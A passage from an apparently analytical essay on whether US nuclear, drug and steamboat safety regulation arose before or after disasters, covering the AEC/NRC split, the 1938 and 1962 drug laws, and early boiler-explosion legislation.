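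The accident partly supports each side. The staff had expected the containment, the sealed steel building around the reactor, to hold in the worst credible accident, and almost nothing escaped in this much milder one. The faults that worried the advisers in 1956, such as bending fuel rods, did not cause the accident. But the cause was a loose piece of metal, the kind of trivial detail Brooks had in mind, and a prototype in a remote place might have revealed it. The AEC had binding power over this reactor ten years before it melted, and had used that power to let the project go ahead while its main safety questions were unresolved.

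### Insurance against an accident that had not happened

Companies also worried about safety, mainly because of what an accident might cost them. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but the electrical manufacturers and utilities thought this was too little. General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that without a government scheme it would stop work on the Dresden power station near Chicago. Consolidated Edison said it would build its Indian Point plant, near New York City, but would not load the fuel.

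Congress had to rely on estimates of the damage an accident might cause. In 1956 Libby estimated that a medium-sized reactor that released all its radioactive products might kill 20 to 50 people and cause up to $200 million in property damage. Senator Anderson used such figures to argue for capping the government's share. The AEC then revised them because Libby had measured the reactor's size by its heat output, while most people thought in terms of electricity. For a plant the size of Dresden, the new estimate for a full release ranged from $180 million to $900 million.

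The Price-Anderson Act, which became law in September 1957, added $500 million of government cover to the insurers' $60 million. It limited companies' liability, and if claims exceeded the $560 million total, victims would share that amount unless Congress voted more. Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, because he did not want to give the industry unlimited cover. The total was well below the AEC's own upper estimate of the damage from an accident at a single large plant.

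The Act's stated aims, which the U.S. Code still lists together, were to protect the public and to encourage the development of the industry. Accident victims could expect more money under it than a bankrupt utility would have paid them. Yet Walker and Wellock call the Act largely promotional in its motives, and the evidence supports them. The companies asked for it, the AEC pressed for it to attract investment, and nobody seems to have campaigned for it on behalf of people who lived near reactors. Holifield, who was among the members of Congress least likely to vote against nuclear projects, objected that it would let companies gamble with the lives of people in nearby cities. He argued that if insurers would not fully cover reactors, the government should build the first ones itself on remote sites.

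Wiener expects the threat of lawsuits to do little to prevent the very largest harms. In this case the threat worked, at least on the companies, which said they would stop building until someone limited their losses, and Congress then did so.

Anderson used the bill to get some safety reforms passed. After the Detroit dispute over a withheld letter, his staff had studied whether to split promotion and regulation between separate agencies. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because it would be hard to find qualified people for an agency that only regulated, and recommended smaller changes instead. The safety advisers became a statutory body, the AEC had to publish their reports on licence applications, and every reactor application had to have a public hearing. The AEC disliked all three changes but did not fight them, because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted.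 These rules grew out of the Detroit dispute and came nine years before the accident at Fermi 1.

### How the AEC lost its public

The idea of splitting the AEC was therefore almost as old as its power to license reactors, but the split took another eighteen years. In July 1959, a blockage of the sodium coolant in an experimental reactor in California partly melted 13 of its 43 fuel assemblies, according to the Department of Energy's *Sodium Reactor Experiment (SRE) Accident*. In January 1961, a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. The Fermi 1 accident followed in 1966. None of these accidents led Congress to change who regulated reactors, and Walker and Wellock's account of the split does not list any of them as a cause.

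Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them far larger than any reactor then running. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly.

The larger reactors also created a new safety problem. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and if a big pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel may melt. Experts had trusted the containment of small reactors to hold even if that happened, but in 1967 a task force told the AEC that the containment of large ones might fail. The public's safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which pumps water into the reactor after a leak, and nobody had properly tested one.

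In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real plant in many ways, so the result did not prove that the systems would fail, but it showed that the calculations behind them were unreliable. The AEC had earlier diverted money from research on this kind of reactor to its favoured project, the fast breeder. After the tests, it tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and rushed out interim rules in June 1971.

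The news came out anyway. Some critics demanded that the government close all 11 operating plants, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories also had doubts about the interim rules. To settle this, the AEC began public hearings in early 1972. They took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The disagreements among the AEC's experts in the testimony became front-page news. The final rules differed from the interim ones in small but important ways.

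The AEC lost in court as well. A law that took effect in January 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC read this duty narrowly because it feared further delays. It relied on other agencies' assessments and considered the environment in licensing hearings only if someone raised the subject. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading made "a mockery of the Act".

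In 1970 the AEC announced that it would develop a permanent store for highly radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, though it had not studied the geology thoroughly. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and by 1972 they had been proved right, which greatly embarrassed the AEC.

Each of these disputes involved a risk that had not yet hurt anyone. Critics could say that the AEC had put the industry's growth ahead of caution, and they could easily blame its dual mandate. One critic compared the AEC to a fox guarding the henhouse. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, tried to recover the agency's reputation. He accepted the Calvert Cliffs ruling and told an industry audience that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's political battles. This pleased many environmentalists, but the disputes went on.

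### The split of 1974

The oil shortage that followed the Arab embargo of 1973 finally moved the proposal forward. President Nixon wanted more nuclear power quickly, and he asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. Nixon had resigned by the time Congress finished, and President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025), the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration opened on January 19, 1975. The latter took over the AEC's laboratories and research and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

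People remember the purpose of the Act differently from how Congress described it. On its blog, the NRC (2014) said the split separated the regulator from the promoter and set an example of credible oversight. The U.S. Senate report on the bill put the consolidation of scattered energy research first, and added that the bill would "at the same time, upgrade the regulation of nuclear power". The conference report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), gave the aim as more efficient management. Holifield submitted that report eighteen years after he first promised a bill to break up the AEC.

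These reports do not show that safety was an afterthought, since official statements of purpose are often bland. The NRC's *Our History* says that supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed on the need for separate agencies. Critics thought that an agency without a duty to promote nuclear power would be stricter. Nixon and the utilities hoped that it would be quicker and, being more trusted, would face fewer challenges. A bill that appealed to both sides had a better chance than one that pleased only the critics, as Holifield's 1956 bill had.

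This is close to Kingdon's account of how stuck proposals pass. The proposal had been around since the 1950s, the hearings and lawsuits kept the problem in the news, and the energy crisis created an opportunity to pass it. That crisis had nothing to do with the dangers of reactors and, if anything, made Congress keener on nuclear power.

The NRC began with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licensing powers under the 1954 Act. The difference was that the commissioners who decided safety questions were no longer responsible for promoting reactors or building weapons.

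### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

The new agency had been open for about two months when fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, in March 1975. A technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle set fire to the insulation around electrical cables for the control room and safety systems. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. Plants relied on backup systems to make a serious accident unlikely, and the fire showed that one small mistake could disable a system and its backups together.

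That October the NRC published the final version of a large study of accident risks that the AEC had commissioned in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study concluded that reactors were much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Other experts objected that it missed many of the ways an accident could start, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

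Two months later, on March 28, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the instruments were unclear, and the operators misread the situation and cut the system's flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. For several days the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel might burn or explode. The governor advised pregnant women and families with small children to leave, and about 144,000 people left the area in five days. The NRC then worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion.

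The containment at Three Mile Island held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. Studies over two decades found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. It was a near miss in terms of casualties, but the financial losses put it roughly at the threshold of a catastrophe. The cleanup alone cost about $1 billion, and the owners lost a nearly new reactor.

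The AEC and the NRC had spent a decade worrying about the rupture of a large pipe, and this accident began with a small valve. Worse, similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, and nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. Most of the NRC's reforms dealt with these failures:

- Operators faced stricter training, testing and licensing, and plants made more use of simulators.
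- The NRC stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant site.
- A new office reviewed reports of faults from all operating plants.
- Each utility had to draw up a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of its plant.

The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences for all plants, which the AEC had never done. Fuel loading and low-power testing resumed in February 1980, and the first new full-power licence followed in August. Over the next nine years the NRC granted more than 40 others. The evacuation rule relied on state and local governments, which unintentionally gave them a way to oppose plants. New York State refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that evacuating the island was impossible, and Massachusetts tried the same with the Seabrook plant in neighbouring New Hampshire.

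President Jimmy Carter had meanwhile appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report in October 1979 blamed the operators' training, the plant's owners and the NRC, and found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived the split. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator answerable to the president. In a 1980 reorganisation plan, Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more authority. The commission also urged the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares reports of faults among them. It is a private body without legal powers, but each company had a strong reason to cooperate, since another accident anywhere would hurt them all.

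The Three Mile Island accident led to changes in the rules, inspections and habits of an agency that already had the power to make them, but not to a new regulator.

### When each law came

The 1946 Act belongs in the class "after a catastrophe elsewhere", because the bombs fell on Japan. It is less certain that the Act was a reaction to them. Officials had planned some kind of agency since 1944, and Congress wanted to control a weapon, not to prevent another Hiroshima. But the bombings ended the secrecy and put the subject before Congress, and it is hard to imagine the same law in 1946 without them. The Act came before any harm from nuclear power stations, which did not yet exist, but it gave the AEC hardly anything to regulate.

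The 1954 Act gave the AEC power over private reactors before they had caused any harm, which is the best evidence that nuclear regulation was anticipatory. But government reactors and bomb laboratories had already had accidents, including a partial meltdown at Chalk River in Canada in 1952, so anyone who counts all nuclear work together should classify the regulation as "after lesser harm". Congress was also legalizing an activity that had been illegal. Any safety rule it wrote was a condition of a right that companies did not yet have, and no existing business stood to lose by it. It is much harder for a legislature to restrain an industry that is already making money.

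The 1974 Act followed near misses, scandals and three deaths at a military reactor, but not a catastrophe. It created a new agency with mostly existing powers. If regulation began when the government gained the power to stop a dangerous reactor, it dates from 1954 rather than 1974.

It was partly luck that the NRC was created before the Browns Ferry fire and the Three Mile Island accident. If the bill had taken until the summer of 1975, the fire would have come first, and if it had taken until 1980, both accidents would have. Either one would then have looked like the obvious cause of the NRC, although the reasons for splitting the AEC had been on record for years.

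## Did drug regulation depend on deaths?

American drug law shows much less evidence of foresight than nuclear law. Congress passed its four main drug-safety laws in 1902, 1906, 1938 and 1962, each after deaths, birth defects or a newspaper scandal. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the FDA, calls the agency a particularly apt example of government growing from one crisis to the next. The magazine Asterisk dates the modern FDA to the laws of 1938 and 1962 and notes that both followed well-publicised tragedies.

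In at least three of the four drug cases, reformers already had a bill in Congress, and the best-known new rule of 1962 had little to do with the disaster that preceded it. This complicates the tragedy narrative, in which a disaster outrages the public and forces legislators to act, even though drugs should be its easiest case.

### Antitoxin and vaccine, 1902

In 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin, which was made from horse blood. The city had produced the antitoxin itself, some of it from a horse that had developed tetanus. That autumn, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, also died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. In July 1902, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, the first entry in the list of major drug laws in *History of Federal Regulation*. The act required companies to have a federal licence to sell vaccines,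 antitoxins and similar products across state lines, and it allowed federal officers to inspect their plants.

Twenty-two deaths fall well short of a catastrophe, so the 1902 law belongs in the class "after lesser harm". It was still a strong law, because it let the government keep a maker out of the market altogether. Congress granted no such power over ordinary medicines until 1938. It probably helped that few firms made vaccines and that the victims were children. The federal public health service handled the licensing until the FDA took over in 1972.

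### Whiskey, baking powder and the 1906 Act

People usually credit the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 to *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meat-packing plants. By then, pure-food bills had been failing in Congress for more than twenty years. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap 2006) uses the Act to test three explanations of why regulators arise. The first is that regulation served the public interest, because federal inspectors could find out what was in processed food and bottled medicine when shoppers could not. The second, Stigler's, is that firms wanted a law to handicap their rivals. The third is that officials who wanted larger budgets and journalists who wanted readers together frightened the public into demanding a law.

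They found some support for all three. In the late nineteenth century, new products such as margarine, refrigerated beef and blended whiskey were undercutting older ones, and makers of the older products called the new ones impure and asked for laws against them. Shoppers also had reason to worry, because chemists kept finding watered milk and lard mixed with cottonseed oil, although there was little evidence that manufactured food was killing people in large numbers. Nearly every state passed a pure-food law between 1880 and 1900, but only half of the laws put an agency in charge of enforcement, and no state could control factories in other states. Large wholesalers complained that they needed a lawyer for each state and asked for a single national law.

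Harvey Wiley, who ran the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, stood to gain from a federal law because his bureau would enforce it. He tested preservatives on a group of department employees, whom newspapers called the "poison squad", and spoke regularly to women's clubs about adulterated food.

Every bill offended somebody because so many interests were involved. Senator Paddock of Nebraska got one through the Senate in 1892, but producers of cottonseed oil had it stopped in the House. Makers of the two kinds of baking powder each opposed any wording that might favour the other. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels to identify blends, but blenders did not want to reveal their recipes. Makers of patent medicines, which were heavily advertised remedies sold without a prescription, opposed any bill that covered their products, as did the newspapers that depended on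 their advertising.

In the autumn of 1905, the magazine *Collier's* published articles by Samuel Hopkins Adams on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, and women's groups sent Congress many petitions. To measure the effect, Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes. In their data, 32 percent of votes in March 1903 favoured taking up a bill much like the later Act, and 71 percent favoured the bill that became the Act when the Senate passed it on February 21, 1906. For each vote, they estimated how a senator's choice depended on the industries in his state and the strength there of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, a reform group, after allowing for party and ideology.

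In 1903, senators from states that made straight whiskey were 42 percentage points more likely to vote yes, while those from states with blended whiskey or a large patent-medicine industry were less likely to. The temperance union's strength had no clear effect. In 1906, the union's strength had a strong effect, and the influence of the blenders and patent-medicine makers was no longer statistically significant. Senators from straight-whiskey states were still 39 points more likely to vote yes. Law and Libecap conclude that all three explanations are partly right, and that journalism ended the stalemate by bringing in consumers and making it politically risky to side with the industries that objected.

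This is good evidence that business rivalry mattered, since the whiskey effect appears in both votes. The evidence on journalism is weaker, because one vote was about taking up a bill and the other about passing it, and by 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt was pressing his party to support the law. Judging by Law and Libecap's standard errors, the changes in the influence of the temperance union and the patent-medicine makers could also be due to chance, though the change for the blenders is too large for that. *The Jungle* came out as a book a few days after the Senate voted. A small weekly had already serialized it, but Adams's articles are more likely to have influenced the senators. The novel led more directly to the Meat Inspection Act of the same year, and it may have helped the drug bill in the House.

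The 1906 Act therefore followed scandal and slow harm rather than a single disaster. Wiley's bureau could act against a product only after it was on sale, and it had to win in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover false claims to cure a disease. Congress extended it to such claims the next year, but only where the government could prove fraud. According to Law and Libecap, the bureau never managed to control the patent-medicine industry, which had provoked most of the outcry. They suggest that the bureau itself may have gained the most lasting benefit.

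Suzanne Junod (2018), a historian at the FDA, takes a more favorable view of the law in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*. She says its first decade was a success by almost any measure because consumers gained confidence in what they bought. But her examples from the next decade show that sellers could easily get around it. The sellers of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt, printed almost nothing on the box and made their claims on the radio, where the Act did not apply. One doctor said the crystals were liable to rupture the appendix.

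### A bill without a disaster, 1933

In 1930 thousands of Americans lost the use of their legs after drinking Jamaica ginger, an alcoholic remedy popular during Prohibition, which a Boston firm had adulterated. The country already had a drug regulator, but *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* reports that the catastrophe did not change public policy. The firm's two partners received fines and probation, and one later began a two-year prison term. An association of victims, which claimed 30,000 members, asked for federal compensation and got none. Neighbours, and even some of the victims, thought the drinkers were to blame.

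The reform bill that became the 1938 law began with a routine letter about lead arsenate, an insecticide, on fruit. Early in 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, sent the letter back, and Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, went to explain it. Campbell used the meeting to describe the other problems with the 1906 Act and, according to Junod, left with permission to draft a replacement. David Cavers, a law professor who helped with the drafting, gives Tugwell more of the credit. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, he recalls that Tugwell knew the critics who had written best-selling books about worthless and dangerous products.

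Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor and former New York City health commissioner, introduced the bill on June 12, 1933. The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it put together an exhibition of products that it could not stop under the old law. A reporter named the exhibition the "American Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, a tonic containing radium, and Banbar, a "cure" for diabetes made from a weed. Banbar was harmless in itself, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. The government had prosecuted its maker for fraud and lost.

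These deaths were spread over time, and the newspapers barely covered the bill. Cavers found that the *New York Times* put it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blames publishers' fear of losing advertising, and Roosevelt, who supported the bill but never made it a priority. The industries had members in every congressional district. Vick Chemical and the maker of Listerine backed a campaign to limit the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 for such a limit. Apple growers, who had quarrelled with the department over insecticide, wanted judges to be able to overrule its scientists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lobbied to keep control of advertising. This killed the bill in June 1936, when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police even advertisements that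 affected health.

None of this included the power to check a medicine before anyone could sell it. Tugwell's drafters were told to keep the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations and the Department of Justice took them to court. Cavers thought licensing would have protected consumers much better, but that Congress would never have accepted it. He also doubted whether the science was ready.

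### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was saving people with streptococcal infections, and most companies sold it as tablets or capsules. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The solvent made up 72 percent of the product, according to Akst (2013), in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, and the company added raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel. Its laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, taste and smell, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. Cavers points out that testing it on a few animals or briefly searching the published literature would have shown that it was. By September 1937 the company had shipped 240 gallons.

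In October six patients in Tulsa, Oklahoma, died of kidney failure. The medicine killed 105 people by Akst's count (71 adults and 34 children) and 107 by Junod's. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, counted at least 73. Most victims were ill and in great pain for one to three weeks.

Massengill had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking them to return the product, but the telegrams did not say that it could kill. The FDA made the company send a stronger message and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. Some doctors denied having prescribed the medicine, and some pharmacists denied having sold it. Inspectors proved one doctor's denial false when they found the bottle on his patient's grave. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Junod repeats an estimate that the full amount could have killed more than 4,000 people.

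The FDA could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir". An elixir had to contain alcohol, and this product had none, so it was mislabelled. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal basis for the seizure, because selling an untested poison as medicine was not an offence. The company paid a $26,000 fine, the largest under the 1906 Act, for the false name and other labelling violations.

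### What the deaths changed in the bill

Within weeks Copeland introduced a short separate bill that would have barred companies from selling a new drug "not generally recognized as safe" across state lines until the Secretary of Agriculture had found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, which a House committee added to the main bill. After five years of fighting over almost every other clause, the Senate passed Copeland's version without debate in May 1938.

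This was premarket approval, a rule that nobody may sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Some current proposals on AI use it as a model. The final law required a company to send the FDA evidence of safety and let it start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), a medical history of the poisoning, describes the change as the end of the FDA's time as mainly a policing agency.

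There is a very strong case that the deaths led to this clause. Cavers, who had worked on the earlier drafts, calls them "directly responsible" for it. He adds that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills, since none required a test before sale. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who wrote *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* with Gisela Sin, told WNYC Studios that the sulfanilamide tragedy did the most to bring about premarket approval.

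It is much less clear whether the deaths got the rest of the bill passed. According to the FDA's own history, the public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress", and Junod doubts whether it could have passed without public support. But Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and he saw the danger as a weak law. He admits to being a biased judge, but his bias would hardly lead him to play down the deaths, since they had strengthened his bill.

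The bill may have passed for another reason. A dispute over who would regulate advertising had killed it in 1936, and Congress settled that dispute in March 1938 with a separate law that left advertising to the FTC. The House then had much less reason to delay the rest of the bill. The FDA lost the dispute about five months after the poisoning, when public sympathy for the agency should have been strong.

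The deaths did not deter the apple growers either. They persuaded a House committee to add a provision letting any of more than 80 district courts block a new regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, wrote that it would be better to keep the 1906 law than to pass the bill with this provision. The House passed it anyway on June 1, 1938, and negotiators from the two chambers then softened the provision. Roosevelt signed the law on June 25.

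The deaths led to one clause that nobody had thought possible and probably hastened the vote, but organised industries still won on points that mattered to them. The law's other provisions, such as authority over cosmetics and medical devices, factory inspections and the use of court injunctions, addressed complaints that the FDA had been making for years.

The new clause only partly fits Kingdon's theory. A bill was waiting when the policy window opened, as he would expect, but legislators wrote its most important provision after the disaster. Some scientists still criticize the result. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 paper, argues that lawmakers adopted animal testing in haste because of the poisoning, even though animals predict human reactions badly. Copeland did move fast, but Congress then had about seven months to change the clause.

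### How officials presented the poisoning

Jamaica ginger had injured many more people than the elixir killed, and Congress did nothing. Congress acted after the elixir partly because most of its victims had taken a medicine on a doctor's advice, and a third of them were children. But according to the Reason Foundation's review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, newspapers at first treated the story as one about black southerners taking a drug for venereal disease. The American Medical Association, which had broken the news, and Massengill stressed that one group of patients had been seeing a black doctor. If that version had lasted, the public might have treated these victims much as it had treated those of Jamaica ginger.

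FDA officials took reporters along on the search for bottles. Wallace gave out photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after her mother gave her the medicine for a sore throat. Both houses of Congress asked his department for a report, so the department that wanted a stronger law also wrote the official account of the disaster. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the report included the girl's photograph and a letter, and described the deaths as avoidable and as calling for a change in the law. Mothers of young victims wrote to Roosevelt, the American Council on Science and Health notes, and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible bill.

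Someone may even have tried to use a rumour about a Hollywood film to help pass the bill. Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer, had sold the film rights to her book about the "Chamber of Horrors". In an account that Junod found among her papers, Lamb described a rumour that spread when the bill seemed stuck in the Senate. It held that Shirley Temple, the most famous child in America, might play a victim of the elixir. One of the last opponents was heard swearing about it on the Senate floor. Lamb hinted that somebody had started the rumour on purpose, but Junod doesn't vouch for the story.

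The officials' account of the danger was accurate, since the deaths were avoidable and the law was at fault, while the early newspaper version was misleading. But the officials also chose which remedy to propose. The deaths from a poisonous solvent could have led to a rule about solvents or to heavier penalties for careless firms. The officials argued instead for government licensing of every new drug, and Congress enacted something close to it.

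### Thalidomide and a bill about prices, 1962

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug companies' prices, a common worry at the time. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of one anti-inflammatory drug, describes British officials in the 1950s asking whether expensive new medicines were worth what the National Health Service paid for them. They decided against controlling costs, partly to protect British drug exports. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have weakened drug patents and made companies prove that their drugs worked, so that patients did not pay high prices for useless ones. Opponents had stripped out much of the bill by the summer of 1962.

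Meanwhile the clause that Congress had added in 1938 was keeping thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, off the American market. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. As a student in Chicago she had helped with the research that identified the poison in the elixir. If she had done nothing for 60 days, the company could have started selling the drug. She replied that the company had not shown it to be safe, and she kept asking for better evidence for more than a year while the company complained to her superiors. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company soon withdrew its application.

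Thalidomide harmed thousands of children, nearly all of them outside the United States. Some American cases occurred because the 1938 law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing with hardly any supervision, and the company seeking approval for thalidomide had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug, and she became a national hero. The story immediately revived Kefauver's bill, and Congress passed it in October.

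The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it gave the FDA authority over clinical trials. Companies now had to wait for the agency's approval, whereas before they could sell a drug if the agency did not object. The final law omitted the measures on patents, which had been central to Kefauver's attack on prices.

Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The rules on clinical trials did respond to what had happened in the United States, but the effectiveness requirement passed because it was already in the bill when the public became interested in drugs. The requirement also suited the FDA. According to the Reason Foundation's review, the agency had begun weighing drugs' benefits against their risks under the 1938 law, while critics argued that it had no authority to do so.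 The FDA used its success with thalidomide to get that authority written into law.

Congress gave the FDA more power after the agency had succeeded in keeping thalidomide off the American market. The catastrophe happened mostly in other countries, and for Americans it was closer to a near miss. Frightening photographs from Europe and the story of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer hailed as a heroine for blocking the drug, were still enough to persuade Congress to act.

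Britain had no comparable regulator, and thalidomide had been on sale there. After the disaster, the government created the Committee on Safety of Drugs and a yellow card system for doctors to report bad reactions. The committee depended on companies' cooperation until a 1968 act gave it legal force. The disaster therefore led Britain to create a new body with little power and the United States to greatly strengthen an existing agency.

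### An early agency with late powers

| Law | What had happened | Timing class | Main new power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 22 children died of tetanus | After lesser harm | License makers of vaccines and antitoxins |
| 1906 | Scandals over food and patent medicines | After lesser harm | Act against impure or mislabelled goods already on sale |
| 1938 | About 105 people died from one medicine | After a catastrophe at home | Block new drugs not shown to be safe |
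| 1962 | Thousands of birth defects, mostly in other countries | After a catastrophe elsewhere | Require proof that drugs work, and supervise trials |

The United States had a drug regulator before the worst drug disasters, but the agency gained its strongest powers after them. Congress acted in 1906 after years of campaigning and commercial quarrels, without a mass poisoning, so the tragedy narrative explains the regulator's origin badly. It does explain why a regulator could first keep a dangerous new medicine from the public in 1938. That power matters more to patients than the regulator's origin, because before 1938 the FDA could do little about a drug like Elixir Sulfanilamide until people had started dying.

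The early agency still made a large difference to what happened after the disasters. In 1937 it had inspectors, lawyers who knew the gaps in the old law and a bill already before Congress. Without them, the elixir would probably have killed more people, and the public's anger might have faded before anyone had drafted a remedy. But having an agency was not enough, since the FDA also existed in 1930, when the Jamaica ginger poisoning led to no new law.

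Founding the agency early may also have weakened demand for stronger regulation. Cavers thought that most people in the 1920s had no idea how little the 1906 Act protected them. Shoppers who believed that the government had already checked their medicines had no reason to demand that it do so. The government had been licensing vaccine makers since 1902, which gave Congress a model, but for 36 years nobody managed to extend it to the medicines that most people took.

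## How do other regulators sort into before and after?

Congress licensed steamboat engineers fifty years before it licensed vaccine makers. It passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871, which the usual accounts link to the famous wrecks of the Moselle, the Henry Clay and the Sultana, respectively. Before each wreck, somebody had proposed a remedy or at least named the fault, but by then Congress had also seen many earlier wrecks.

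### Exploding boilers

Early steamboats often blew up at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fire going to save time at departure. As the water level fell, the fire weakened the exposed metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) repeats an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

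Congress first considered a steamboat law in 1824, after the Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but the bill died in the rush of other business. In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed some 40 to 60 people. The House asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to experiment on boilers. Its researchers blew up test boilers and disproved the popular theory that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. In 1832, before they had finished, a House committee proposed licences for all steamboats and a pressure test of every boiler at least every three months, but the bill did not pass. Alabama and several other states passed laws, but these applied only to travel within each state, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains.

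The best-known explanation for the delay comes from the historian John G. Burke. His "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) argued that Americans believed the government had no right to interfere in private business until the explosions changed their minds. The legal scholar Mashaw (2008) checked Burke's sources and found little support for the claim that Americans had believed this. The 1832 committee raised the constitutional question and then dropped it. Most of its report dealt with the scientific evidence, and it doubted that Congress knew enough to prescribe how anyone should build a boat. Burke also wrote that owners had told the Treasury's investigators that the government had no right to interfere, but Mashaw found no such claim in the Treasury secretary's letter. If Mashaw is right, ignorance held Congress back more than principle did, and the experiments may have mattered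 as much as the deaths.

### The Moselle and the law of 1838

On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded moments after it left Cincinnati. Estimates of the dead range from 81 (White 2019, *Blood and Steam*) to 151 (Langlois and colleagues). The day after the explosion, the mayor of Cincinnati held a meeting that called on Congress to intervene, and on July 7 Congress passed its first steamboat safety law. Scullin, in *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster*, describes the law as a response to the Moselle and earlier explosions.

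The Senate, however, had started work on the bill months earlier. Brockmann's *Introduction* to a study of the law reproduces a draft dated January 9, 1838. President Van Buren had asked for legislation, and the Senate passed its bill early that year. According to Langlois and colleagues, the Moselle disaster prompted the House to act. Kingdon would expect this pattern, in which a disaster leads Congress to finish passing a bill that is already halfway through.

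Catastrophes had already occurred when the Senate acted. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, lists the Ben Sherrod, which burned and exploded on the Mississippi in 1837, killing more than 125 people, and the Home, which sank off Cape Hatteras the same year, killing 95 passengers. More than 100 people died on the Oronoko four days before the Moselle disaster. Between 1831 and 1838, explosions also killed three congressmen and a senator. Explosions alone were killing about a hundred people a year, so any steamboat law was bound to follow some wreck by a few months, whatever had prompted it. The date of the nearest wreck is therefore weak evidence of what caused the law.

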